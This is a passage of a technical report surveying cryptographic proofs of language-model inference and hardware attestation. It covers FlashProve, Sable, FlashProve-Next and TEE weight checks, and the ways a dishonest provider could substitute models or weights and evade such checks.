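Repeatedly folding the list of weights in half gives the value of W̃ at a point. In the example, the weights form two rows, (1, 2) and (3, 4). Setting u = 2 adds −1 times the first row to 2 times the second, which gives (5, 6). Setting k = 4 then adds −3 times 5 to 4 times 6, which gives 9, the value of W̃ at u = 2 and k = 4.

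A list of billions of weights is too long for the verifier to fold, so in hash-based systems the provider folds it, commits to each shorter list, and reveals the values at a few random positions in every list. The verifier checks that these values fold correctly. A few positions are enough because the lists are Reed–Solomon encoded. Sable folds at fresh random points and uses another sumcheck to connect the result to the point it needs. The first list must match the published commitment, so a substitute model fails this check even if the provider ran it correctly.

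### Removing the interaction

In an interactive proof, the verifier sends random challenges throughout, so a provider would have to hold a live exchange with every customer. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the provider instead computes each challenge as a hash of everything that came before it, including the commitment, the prompt and the response. The provider can't pick a convenient challenge, because changing any earlier message changes the hash.

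The provider can, however, try many variations in private, so the chance that a false claim passes must be extremely small. Solberg calculates this chance as 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt for Sable. A provider that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes to try to get a false claim accepted would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁴³, or one in nine trillion.

Without the live exchange, the customer can also forward a proof to someone else. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, Anthropic suggests that a software developer could, for example, use such a proof to show that an advanced cybersecurity model checked a library for vulnerabilities.

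### What the verifier receives and checks

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), whose subject is committed weights that make the computation trivial, writes the check as

*Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π) ∈ {accept, reject}*

Here A is the model's public architecture, x the prompt, y the response, Com(W) the commitment and π the proof. The customer already has x and y, and should take the commitment from a public log instead of from the provider's reply. The verifying program then does the following:

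- It recomputes every challenge by hashing the messages in the proof.
- It checks the sum in each sumcheck round and the totals for the lookups.
- It checks the revealed values against the weight commitment.
- It checks that the response follows from the model's final scores under the stated rule for choosing tokens.

If any check fails, the program rejects the proof. It never runs the model and never sees the weights as a whole.

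### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that generates cryptographic proofs of inference for a 400-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as protection against routing services that secretly substitute models and attackers who tamper with responses.

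They tested it on a public 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so its layers contain many sub-networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. Only about 17 billion of its parameters are active per token.

#### Commitment and proof

FlashProve splits the work into an offline and an online phase. In the offline phase, the provider commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Each customer downloads 6.5 MB of commitment data once.

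In the online phase, the provider makes a proof for each request, but it can do so after the customer has received the answer. A model generates text one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Once a reply exists, the model can process all its tokens together, as it does with a prompt in the step called prefill. FlashProve proves this faster pass for many stored requests at once.

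Batching greatly increases proving throughput. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 17 tokens per second for a single request on one H100 GPU and 111 for a batch of 24. A batch of 64 reaches 123, but Anthropic's performance guide lists that size as unreliable on an 80 GB card. At these speeds, a proof for a full 1,024-token request takes about a minute alone, or nearly four minutes in a batch of 24. The customer gets the answer at the usual speed and the proof later.

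The work FlashProve's prover does grows with the model's 17 billion active parameters, not all 400 billion. The prover streams the weights from ordinary memory one layer at a time, so it needs only one GPU, but the machine must have about 290 GB of that memory. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it works in batches.

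Each proof is 18.78 MB, several thousand times the size of the text it covers. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, without a GPU. The proofs therefore suit an auditor who samples answers better than a phone app that checks every message. FlashProve builds its commitments from hash functions, which makes the proofs larger but should help them withstand attacks by quantum computers.

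#### Lean proofs and a second verifier

A mistake in the protocol could let false proofs pass and be hard to spot, so the team wrote its main security arguments in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The arguments cover completeness (an honest provider's proofs pass), soundness (false claims almost never pass) and zero knowledge. Constantin reports that Claude helped build FlashProve, and that the team used Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

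One verifier is a fast C++ program for everyday use. The other is a slow Lean program, which the team proved accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. The two agreed on every test proof. This is good evidence that the C++ program is correct, but not a guarantee, because an attacker would look for an untested input.

Pogorelec also notes that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the three match. Someone still has to check whether the Lean statements express the right claims. The prover isn't formally verified. That matters less for soundness, since the verifier should reject a faulty prover's mistakes, but a bug in how the prover masks the weights could leak them.

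#### What one proof covers

According to Solberg, who built a competing system, a proof under FlashProve's default policy covers a text of up to 1,024 tokens and checks only the one token that follows it. This is narrower than the description in news reports, which say FlashProve proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Checking every token of a 500-token reply would take 500 proofs. If each text filled the whole 1,024 tokens, that would be about 77 minutes of GPU time and over 9 GB of data.

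An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but its standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. This policy is more useful for most customers, but it proves less as the standard gets looser, because a provider might be able to pass off some tokens from a similar, cheaper model.

FlashProve has other limits as well:

- It assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial APIs usually pick at random in proportion to the scores, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice.
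- It doesn't check where a reply ends, so a provider could cut an answer short and still have a valid proof.
- The 1,024 tokens include the prompt. Hidden instructions or a retrieved document could fill that space before the customer's question begins.
- It proves an integer version of the model, whose first choice differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of test texts.

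Anthropic called the release "intermediate progress", and Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab has plans to deploy the system.

### The cost of proving compared with serving

Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as serving across all runs, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. The ratio is higher at heavy load because vLLM uses GPUs more efficiently when it processes many requests together.

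Constantin writes that proving takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally, but Song describes the baseline as prefill time. The figures fit Song's description better. If proving runs at 111 tokens per second and serving is 72 times faster, each GPU serves about 8,000 tokens per second, which is more typical of processing prompts (prefill) than of generating replies.

If the baseline is prefill, the ratio overstates the overhead for requests with long replies. If generating a token takes ten times as much GPU time as reading one, a request that is half prompt and half reply takes 5.5 times as much GPU time as prefilling the same number of tokens, and a ratio of 94 falls to about 17. This reduction applies only when one proof covers the whole reply. Under the default policy, each additional token needs another proof, so the overhead would be far greater.

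Sable's ratio looks lower, at 41 to 50, but Solberg measured it against a serving program written for Sable's own integer model. If that program is slower than vLLM, the ratio understates the overhead of proving. Absolute prices are easier to interpret. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, or about $16 per million tokens. A provider could charge that to customers who ask for a proof, or prove only some requests.

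### Renewing the commitment

FlashProve can prove at most 688,127 batches per commitment, because each proof reveals a few places in the encoded weights and the randomness that hides the rest eventually runs out. At 24 requests per batch, this gives the 16 million requests that Anthropic mentions. A provider that proved requests one at a time would use up its commitment after 688,127 requests.

One GPU running continuously would take almost five years to process 688,127 full batches. A provider running 1,000 GPUs on the same commitment would use it up in less than two days. Making a new commitment takes only 39 minutes, but each one must again be tied to the training lineage.

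Linking FlashProve to the training side is harder because FlashProve uses hashes and a 64-bit field, unlike zkLLMPoT, the system from Liang and colleagues. The link requires the slower comparison of integer sums and a proof of the quantization to 4 bits. A provider can do this once, for its first FlashProve commitment. Each renewal then needs only the quick test at a random point, because the old and new commitments use the same field.

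An inference prover that shared the training system's format would need fewer steps. zkLLMPoT reuses zkLLM's field and curve code, so the two might be able to share a commitment directly if they also rounded the weights the same way. But zkLLM is much slower than FlashProve.

### Earlier systems and current alternatives

In 2024, zkLLM extended proofs of inference to language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues report a proving time of 803 seconds for a 2,048-token prompt, or 0.39 seconds per token, on one A100 GPU. FlashProve takes about 0.009 seconds per token, on a newer GPU and a model with slightly more active parameters. zkLLM's proofs are much smaller, at under 200 kB, because its commitment is based on elliptic curves instead of hashes.

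zkGPT followed in 2025 and proved GPT-2 on an ordinary server processor in about 22 seconds. Progress on larger models was uneven: noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* mentions a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) criticises the older systems zkGPT and zkLLM as incomplete. It describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as covering only particular components, such as softmax, although Xia and colleagues credit zkLLM with a full forward pass. DeepProve covers every token of a response by proving that the finished sequence is correct, which avoids reproducing the step-by-step generation inside the proof. It proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and up to 1,855 when several machines share the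 work. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

NanoZK proves a model's inference layer by layer. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) lists its verification time as 24 milliseconds per layer and its proofs as about 70 times smaller than those of EZKL, a general-purpose tool for proving machine-learning models. A customer would need a proof for every layer and would have to check that each layer's output is the next layer's input.

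Sable comes closest to proving what a customer receives. Its proofs cover every generated token, the stopping rule and, unlike FlashProve's, random sampling. The random numbers come from a seed that depends on a value the client supplies, so the provider doesn't control them. Sable also handles up to 16,384 tokens. At that length, attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones, accounts for about half of the work. FlashProve's speed at 1,024 tokens is therefore weak evidence of its speed on long documents.

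| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Weights hidden | Whole responses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Up to 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens, one A100 | Under 200 kB | Yes | No, one forward pass |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 22 s per inference, CPU | — | Yes | No, one token |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | — | Yes | Yes |
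| NanoZK (2026) | — | — | About 1/70 of EZKL's | Yes | Layer by layer |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, one GPU | 134.8 MiB | No | Yes, with sampling |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 9 s per 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, one H100 | 18.78 MB | Yes | One token by default, all tokens by a looser test |

The times come from different hardware, so small differences mean little. Of the two fastest systems in the table, FlashProve hides the weights of a very large model but doesn't check sampling. Sable does check it, but would gradually reveal a closed model's weights. Most commercial APIs serve closed models that sample their answers, so their providers can't use either system in its current form.

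The start-up Attestable has a prover that accepts up to 16,000 tokens, according to noze. The prover also relies on integer matrix products. The company labels its results, measured on a single H100, as alpha.

Solberg plans to address both the size of Sable's proofs and the leak by adding a second proof, which would show in zero knowledge that a verifier had accepted the first. The customer would receive only the second, much smaller proof. Most of the work would be proving the verifier's hashing, which Solberg has cut from 17.8 million to 4.2 million hash steps for a 4,096-token request. At 2.8 microseconds per step, proving the hashing would add about 12 seconds to the 92.5 seconds that the first proof takes. So far, Solberg has built only the component that proves the hashing.

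## Sampled proofs of native serving, and the limits of an accepted proof

FlashProve, Sable and the older provers prove an integer version of a model, while commercial APIs usually run a floating-point version. The two versions sometimes choose different tokens, so an honest provider may send an answer it can't prove.

### Why an honest answer can fail

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The 16-bit format bf16, which is common in production, keeps eight binary digits. After 256, the next number it can store is 258, so 257 rounds back to 256. Starting at 256 and adding 1 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. A GPU adds thousands of products for each intermediate result, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the batch. It usually adds them in a more precise format,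 which makes the rounding differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

Provers use integers partly because integer sums come out the same in any order. But converting a model to integers slightly changes its numbers, which changes its scores for the next token. This usually doesn't affect which token the model picks, because one scores well above the others. If two tokens are nearly tied, though, the integer model may pick a different one from the original model.

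*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) compares the two versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 334,705 positions in Wikipedia text. The versions agreed on the most likely token about 85% of the time. If the disagreements were independent, a 20-token reply would match throughout only about 4% of the time. An earlier integer version produced nonsense because it kept just 12 bits of the running result that each layer passes to the next. Keeping about 24 bits fixed the problem.

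A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model, as Solberg does with Sable, but then it can't use its usual serving software. It could also decline to prove the answers on which the versions disagree. Song points out that these refusals leak information, because they depend on the model's hidden intermediate results. Even if only one response in a million fails for this reason, an attacker can learn something after about a million requests. A dishonest provider could also blame rounding whenever a customer asks for a proof of a substituted answer.

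### Checking the computation that actually ran

FlashProve-Next, which Song released in November 2026, proves a random sample of steps from the floating-point computation itself and allows for rounding in each one.

The provider publishes a hash called the `model_id`, which commits to the weights exactly as deployed, the permitted rounding errors, the sampling rule with its secret key, and any hidden prompts. Customers can't read the hidden prompts, but each proof shows that the full input contained the committed ones, so the provider can't secretly add an instruction to reason less. To change the prompts, the provider must publish a new `model_id`, but it can keep the same commitment to the weights. Unlike FlashProve's, that commitment doesn't need to be replaced after repeated use, because the prover opens the encoded weights inside the zero-knowledge proof instead of revealing parts of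 them.

Each request then goes through four steps:

1. The provider answers with its normal serving software. Small read-only additions record the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step.
2. After the reply, the provider commits to this record, called the trace.
3. A hash of the request, the reply and the trace commitment selects blocks of the computation and individual token choices.
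4. The provider proves that each selected block follows from its recorded inputs and the committed weights, up to rounding, and that each selected token follows the sampling rule.

The provider has to commit to the trace before the blocks are selected. If it knew the selection in advance, it could compute only those blocks honestly and make up the rest.

Each check starts from the inputs that the serving software recorded, so rounding errors don't build up from block to block. The prover computes a reference result and a limit on how far the recorded result may differ from it. For example, storing a number in bf16 can change it by up to 1/256 of its size, so a reference value of 2.56 allows an error of 0.01 for storage alone. Song tested 392,928 honest blocks from two small models, and all stayed within their limits, although some came within 1% of the limit.

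The blocks have to be small for this to work. When Song tried to check whole layers, the possible errors multiplied from one operation to the next. For Qwen3-0.6B, the error limit was typically about 10⁸⁷ times as large as the layer's own contribution, so practically any output would have passed.

An honest provider would also have to change a PyTorch default that lets some long sums use bf16 for partial results. With that default, 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two kinds of operation in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded their limits, by a factor of up to 31. In Song's tests, changing the setting and using more precise final scores together reduced serving speed by 1 to 3%.

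### How many blocks to check

Suppose a fraction s of the computation is bad. A randomly chosen block misses the bad part with probability 1 − s, and k independent choices all miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. If half the computation is bad, ten choices all miss it about one time in a thousand.

Ten would be plenty if the customer picked the blocks. In FlashProve-Next a hash picks them, so a provider can try different random values in its commitment until the selection avoids the bad blocks. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts and wants a total error below 2⁻⁴⁰. Half of this goes to the sampling and the rest to other parts of the proof, so k has to satisfy

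*2⁶⁴ · (1 − s)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹*

which is the same as

*k ≥ 105 · ln 2 / (−ln(1 − s))*

For s = 0.5 this gives exactly 105. For s = 0.1 it gives 72.78/0.10536, or 690.8, so the provider needs 691 samples.

FlashProve-Next takes this number from each of three pools: the computation on the input, the computation on the generated tokens, and the token choices. A single pool would be easy to exploit. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, generation is only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could generate the whole reply with a cheaper model and stay far below the threshold.

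| Bad fraction to detect | Samples per pool | Samples in total | Relative proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The repeated attempts are a practical threat. Lim and Yong built a sampling system that proves an integer model, and measured each attempt at 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. For Llama-2-70B, their system splits the computation into 163 chunks. It always proves the two that contain the prompt and the answer, and samples three of the other 161. A single bad chunk among those 161 therefore escapes detection 98% of the time, so a provider would rarely need a second attempt. Proving the five chunks took 21 minutes, and running the integer model took far longer.

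Lim and Yong conclude that the random choice should come from outside, after the provider has committed to the trace. FlashProve-Next has a mode for this, in which the customer or an auditor keeps the commitment and then supplies a random number. This mode uses 153 samples, enough for an error of 2⁻²⁰ against 2³⁰ attempts.

### What FlashProve-Next tolerates

At the default threshold of 0.5, a provider can get just under half of the computation in each pool wrong, in every response, and still pass. It can also replace just under half of the tokens. Song defends this tolerance by arguing that profitable cheats are coarse. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, substituting a smaller model or quantizing the weights to 4 bits made all of the computation count as bad.

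FlashProve-Next needed a correction to reach that result. A provider can skip a layer, record zeros as the inputs of its matrix products, and pass the check on each product, because any weights multiplied by zero give zero. Song skipped every second layer in this way and saved 38% of the computation, while only about 0.01% of the computation counted as bad. FlashProve-Next now also checks the steps that lead to a selected block, up to three steps back, and 98.7% of the computation counts as bad under the same cheat.

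A provider can still use a related trick, which is to set the prompt's intermediate results to zero above an early layer so that the later layers are consistent with one another. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% of the computation counts as bad. Song excludes the trick as exotic, and nobody has measured how much it harms the answers. If the answers stay usable, a provider would have good reason to try it, so this is probably the weakest point of the guarantee.

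Long prompts leave another gap, because attention gives many earlier tokens almost no weight and leaving them out changes the result by less than the rounding limit. With 32,768 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to skip could save 33 to 37% of the computation in Qwen3-4B. This is an upper bound, since a real provider would have to guess.

### What has run so far

Song labels claims by the evidence behind them, so readers can tell the working system from the planned one. The largest full proof with the default 315 samples is for a short reply from Qwen3-0.6B. Generating the reply took 3.84 seconds and proving it took 65 minutes, about a thousand times as long. The proof is 150 MB and takes 12 seconds to check. It traces the computation back only one step, while the design calls for three.

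A newer prover, on a larger GPU and with 153 samples, takes 9.5 minutes to prove a reply from the same model, 103 times as long as generating the reply. The proof shrinks to 8 MiB and takes 11 seconds to check. For Qwen3-4B, Song has run the prover with only six samples. At 30 billion parameters, only one component works, and it reveals some of the weights and has no link to the reply the customer received.

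So checking a sample hasn't yet brought the overhead of proving below FlashProve's, which is roughly 70 to 95 times the compute needed to read a prompt. The comparison is even less favourable than it looks, because Song's baseline generates one reply at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently. To keep proving from using more compute than serving, a provider could currently prove only about 1% of its responses.

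Recording the trace cut serving speed by 53 to 85% in the first version, but the current version cuts it by 1 to 13% on Qwen3-4B.

Song estimates that a proof for a 32,768-token context would be about one and a half to two times as large as one for 4,096 tokens, but hasn't produced either proof. Song also doesn't yet have a complete argument that the newer prover hides the weights, which the provider of a closed model would need it to do.

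### Checking random paths through the network

Another way to save work is to leave out the zero-knowledge proof and let the verifier recompute a small part of the trace. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from a published commitment to the weights. For each answer, the provider also commits to the values of all the neurons. The verifier then picks a random neuron in the output layer, and the provider reveals that neuron's value, its inputs and the weights connecting them.

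For example, if the inputs are 4 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and 2, the weighted sum has to be 4. The verifier checks this, applies the activation function, then picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check there, until the path reaches the prompt. Anchuri and colleagues found that models often differ mainly in their late layers, so the simpler method of checking isolated neurons could easily miss the difference by sampling an early layer.

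They compared this method with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 ms to commit | 388.3 s to prove |
| Time to verify | 12.4 ms | 2.36 s |
| Proof size | 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

The provider's work is about 67,000 times faster than with zkLLM, but the evidence is much weaker because a path covers only a tiny part of the computation, while zkLLM covers all of it. The method therefore also assumes trace separation, which means that if two models give clearly different outputs, their internal values also differ enough for a random path to reveal the difference.

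The experiments support this assumption for different models. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 texts and found differences in every part of the network, from about 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge traces that would hide a substitution, but over 3.5 million paths, the forged values never came closer than 0.37 to the correct ones. A quantized copy of the same model would probably be harder to detect, because a check that allows for ordinary rounding error may also allow for some quantization error.

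A provider that tampers with the trace directly is more likely to escape detection. If it changes one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1/4,096 chance of revealing the change, and a verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of detecting it. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against such attacks on language models as an open problem.

Each proof also reveals the weights along its path, so a customer who collected thousands of proofs could reconstruct much of the model. The current method therefore suits open-weight models, especially for customers who could download the weights but lack the hardware to run them.

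### Large models that do little work

A valid proof can also mislead a customer about the size of the model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes a provider that commits to a model with a large public architecture and secret weights. The provider chooses the weights so that much of the architecture does nothing.

This is possible because each transformer layer computes a correction and adds it to its input. If the correction is always zero, the layer has no effect. A provider can therefore add such layers to a small model and declare the result as a large model. It skips the added layers when it answers customers and includes them when it has to make a proof. The proof is correct, since the declared model would give the same answers.

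*Hollow-LLM Attack* tests this with a 6-layer model declared to have 12 layers and twice its actual width. A genuine model of the declared size takes 2.4 times as long as the hollow one to process the prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate each token. Proving takes about the same time for both. The provider saves time on every answer but not on the proofs, so the attack is worthwhile mainly when customers request few proofs.

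A provider could evade a proof that no layer consists of zeros by choosing less conspicuous weights with the same effect. The paper's reviewers questioned the motive for the attack, because customers tend to judge a model by its answers, not its number of parameters. The attack matters more where a price or a regulation depends on the model's declared size.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* excludes training history from its scope, so the following reasoning about training lineages is this report's own. Suppose a developer starts a lineage from random weights, generated by a public rule from a public seed, and proves every later step. All layers then start with nonzero weights, and only the declared training can change them. If the developer added empty layers afterwards, the resulting weights wouldn't open the final commitment C. Training might still leave some layers contributing little to the output,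 but the developer couldn't put a small model inside a large one without declaring it.

The rule for the starting weights matters because training doesn't always change a layer whose weights are all zero. In a layer without bias terms, a common design in recent models, the training update for each matrix depends on the other matrices, so if they are all zero, every update is zero too. A developer could set half of the layers to zero at the start, prove every training step correctly, and end with a model in which those layers are still zero. A verifier therefore has to read the declared algorithm, including how it sets the starting weights.

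A lineage offers much less protection if it starts from a private base model whose training hasn't been proven. This is the realistic case today, since nobody can prove the pretraining of a frontier model. The first commitment C₁ fixes the base model's weights but doesn't show where they came from. The developer could add the empty layers before making C₁, and fine-tuning could leave them empty for the same reason. If the base weights are public, as in the fine-tuning system of Akgül and colleagues, anyone can inspect them for empty layers.

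If the conversion between training and serving is unproved, a developer could also add layers there and call the change quantization. A proof that C′ is the output of a public quantization program run on the weights in C prevents this. A proven benchmark score is not enough, because the hollow model gets exactly the same score as the small model inside it.

### What an accepted proof doesn't cover

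A proof covers only the responses it was made for, so the customer's protection also depends on who chooses which responses to prove and whether the provider knows the choice before it answers.

A proof also doesn't identify the machine that did the work. Song defines the claim in FlashProve-Next as possession of a valid trace, wherever it came from. A provider could answer a request in one country and recompute the trace in another. This saves no computing time, but it means a hospital that has to keep patient data in its own country can't use the proof to show that it did. The provider may also write the reply with a cheaper model and then run the advertised model over it. Song accepts this if every token follows the committed sampling rule, because speculative decoding, a standard way to speed up generation, works the same way.

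Finally, a correct computation can produce a false answer. If a model replies that 17 × 24 is 398, a valid proof shows that this model made that mistake. FlashProve-Next also doesn't check the results a model gets from searching the web or running a program. It only commits to them, so a provider could make them up.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs to these tool calls. It adds a proof that each result either came from a particular website over an encrypted connection or was the output of a particular program. It proves the whole exchange between the model and its tools in one pass. For a 512-token exchange with GPT-2, proving takes 0.4 seconds per token, 767 times faster than zkGPT, and checking the proof takes 0.42 seconds. An example with a coding assistant took 100 seconds to prove. These proofs prevent a provider from inventing a search result, though the website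 itself may still be wrong.

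## Hardware attestation of the serving machine and its weights

A customer who is willing to trust a chip maker can get evidence that takes much less computation to produce than a proof of inference. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the customer checks the attestation before sending a request. In the best recent measurements, the TEE lowers throughput by 1 to 3%. But the attestation describes the machine at startup, usually before the weights are loaded.

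### One request to an attested endpoint

Suppose the endpoint is a single server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The provider runs the model in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host system never sees. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both offer this. With TDX, a request goes through these steps:

1. As the virtual machine boots, the processor hashes its firmware, and each layer of software hashes the next before starting it. The hashes cover the operating system's kernel and the kernel command line, a short text of startup settings. Together they make up the measurement.
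2. Software inside the virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, and agrees on encryption keys with it.
3. The serving program reads the weights from disk and copies them to the GPU.
4. The virtual machine generates a key pair for encrypted connections and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
5. The customer sends a nonce, a random number that prevents the provider from replaying an old report. The virtual machine obtains a report with the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the public key.
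6. A separate Intel program on the same server signs the report with a key that Intel has certified.
7. The customer checks the signature against Intel's certificates and compares the measurement with the value published for the provider's software.
8. If everything matches, the customer encrypts the request to the public key from the report and sends it.

The comparison in step 7 needs a trustworthy list of expected values. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, suggest publishing them in a transparency log, as Apple does for its Private Cloud Compute. The customer also has to use the list. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a client program that runs the checks on the customer's computer, but the program compares the measurement with accepted releases only if the customer has specified some. Otherwise the customer learns that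 a genuine TEE answered, but not what software it was running.

### How the GPU joins the protected machine

NVIDIA has published little about how its GPUs support attestation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between the driver and an H100.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. At boot, the GPU combines this secret with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its attestation reports. A chain of five certificates connects the signing key to NVIDIA. They cover the signing key, the individual GPU, the factory's certificate authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. The software that checks a report uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a tampered driver could supply a false one. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether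 the company has revoked any of the certificates.

The GPU's report contains 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration settings, which the checking software compares with reference values from NVIDIA. None of the hashes depend on the model, so a GPU with a substitute model in its memory would produce the same report.

In CORDE, the system that Shiina and colleagues built, software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU's report and starts the serving program only if the check succeeds. The processor's measurement covers this software, so a customer who trusts the software needs to check only the processor's report.

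In confidential mode, the GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data they exchange, and a firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues tried to read the GPU's control registers from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode.

Gu and colleagues also found that the driver and the GPU leave some details of their commands unencrypted, so a malicious host could repeat, reorder or drop commands. They couldn't assess the path that ordinary programs use to move data, including weights, to the GPU, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source.

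### Why the report has to contain the connection's key

Suppose a provider runs the advertised model on machine A, a properly attested server, and a cheaper model on machine B, outside any TEE. A's attestation report contains the measurement and the nonce but no key. The provider's gateway passes the customer's nonce to A and returns A's report, which is genuine and fresh. The customer then sends a question over an ordinary encrypted connection that ends at the gateway, which decrypts the question and passes it to B. Every check succeeds, although A never receives the question.

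Adding a hash of A's public key to the report prevents this. The customer accepts the connection only if the other end proves that it holds the matching private key, which exists only in A's protected memory. The gateway can still forward encrypted data, but only A can decrypt it. This combination of attestation and encryption is called attested TLS.

The protection depends on what A's software does. If the software can export the private key, B can use it to impersonate A. The software could also decrypt the question and send it to B. Shiina and colleagues point out that a confidential virtual machine doesn't restrict its programs' network connections. The customer therefore needs to know that the measured code never exports the key and runs the model locally.

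An attested connection provides proof only to the customer at the other end. Both ends share the keys that authenticate the messages, so the customer could forge a transcript. To produce evidence for an auditor, the machine can sign each response with a separate key that the attestation report covers. Phala returns signed receipts with its responses.

### Weights that load after the measurement

The measurement covers what the machine starts with, which usually doesn't include the weights of a large model. The weights of Kimi K2, for example, take up 554 GB. Providers prefer to keep files of this size on a separate disk so that they can use one virtual machine image for many models. The measurement then stays the same whichever weights are on the disk, so a host could replace the original files with a quantized copy under the same names without changing it.

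The usual remedy is to include a fingerprint of the weights, and the code that checks it, in the measured software. Systems run this check at different times, so they differ in what can change afterwards.

#### Checking digests before loading

CORDE stores the expected hashes of the model's files in a software image that the attestation covers. At startup, a loader hashes the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration, and compares the results with the stored hashes. The serving program, vLLM, loads the model only if they match.

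But vLLM reads the files after the loader has finished. If the files are on a disk that the host controls, the host could supply the correct bytes for the check and different ones for loading. CORDE's inference software keeps temporary files in the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the host can't make this swap if the weights are stored there too. The memory must then hold the whole model. Shiina and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model (about 64 GB) on a virtual machine with 320 GB of memory, which would have been too little for Kimi K2.

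#### Checking every disk read

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in TEEs, closes this gap with a tool called Modelwrap. It packs the model's files into a read-only disk image and divides the image into 4 KB blocks. It hashes each block, then hashes those hashes in groups of 128, and repeats the grouping until a single root hash remains. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, so this takes four rounds of grouping. These hashes add about 0.8% to the size of the image.

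Tinfoil puts the root hash in the kernel command line, which the measurement covers. When a program reads a block, a Linux component called dm-verity hashes it and checks the result against the tree. If the block doesn't match, the program gets a read error instead of the data. Swapping files after an earlier check doesn't help a host, because dm-verity checks every read.

A provider has to build the image only once per version, which took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for Kimi K2. With dm-verity verification, the first read from a fast disk takes about 80% longer. After that, the model runs at full speed because the weights are in GPU memory and need no further checks.

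This also means that dm-verity can't detect later changes. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *EnclaveX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software on many servers, can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. The administrator can then act with full privileges, and could probably load different weights, while the boot measurement remains valid. EnclaveX limits this danger by also measuring the running application and releasing secrets such as decryption keys only to the expected program.

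The serving program can also change the model without an intruder. For example, vLLM can attach adapters or quantize weights as it loads them. A verifier therefore has to check that the measured startup settings turn these options off and point vLLM to the protected disk.

#### Hashing on the GPU

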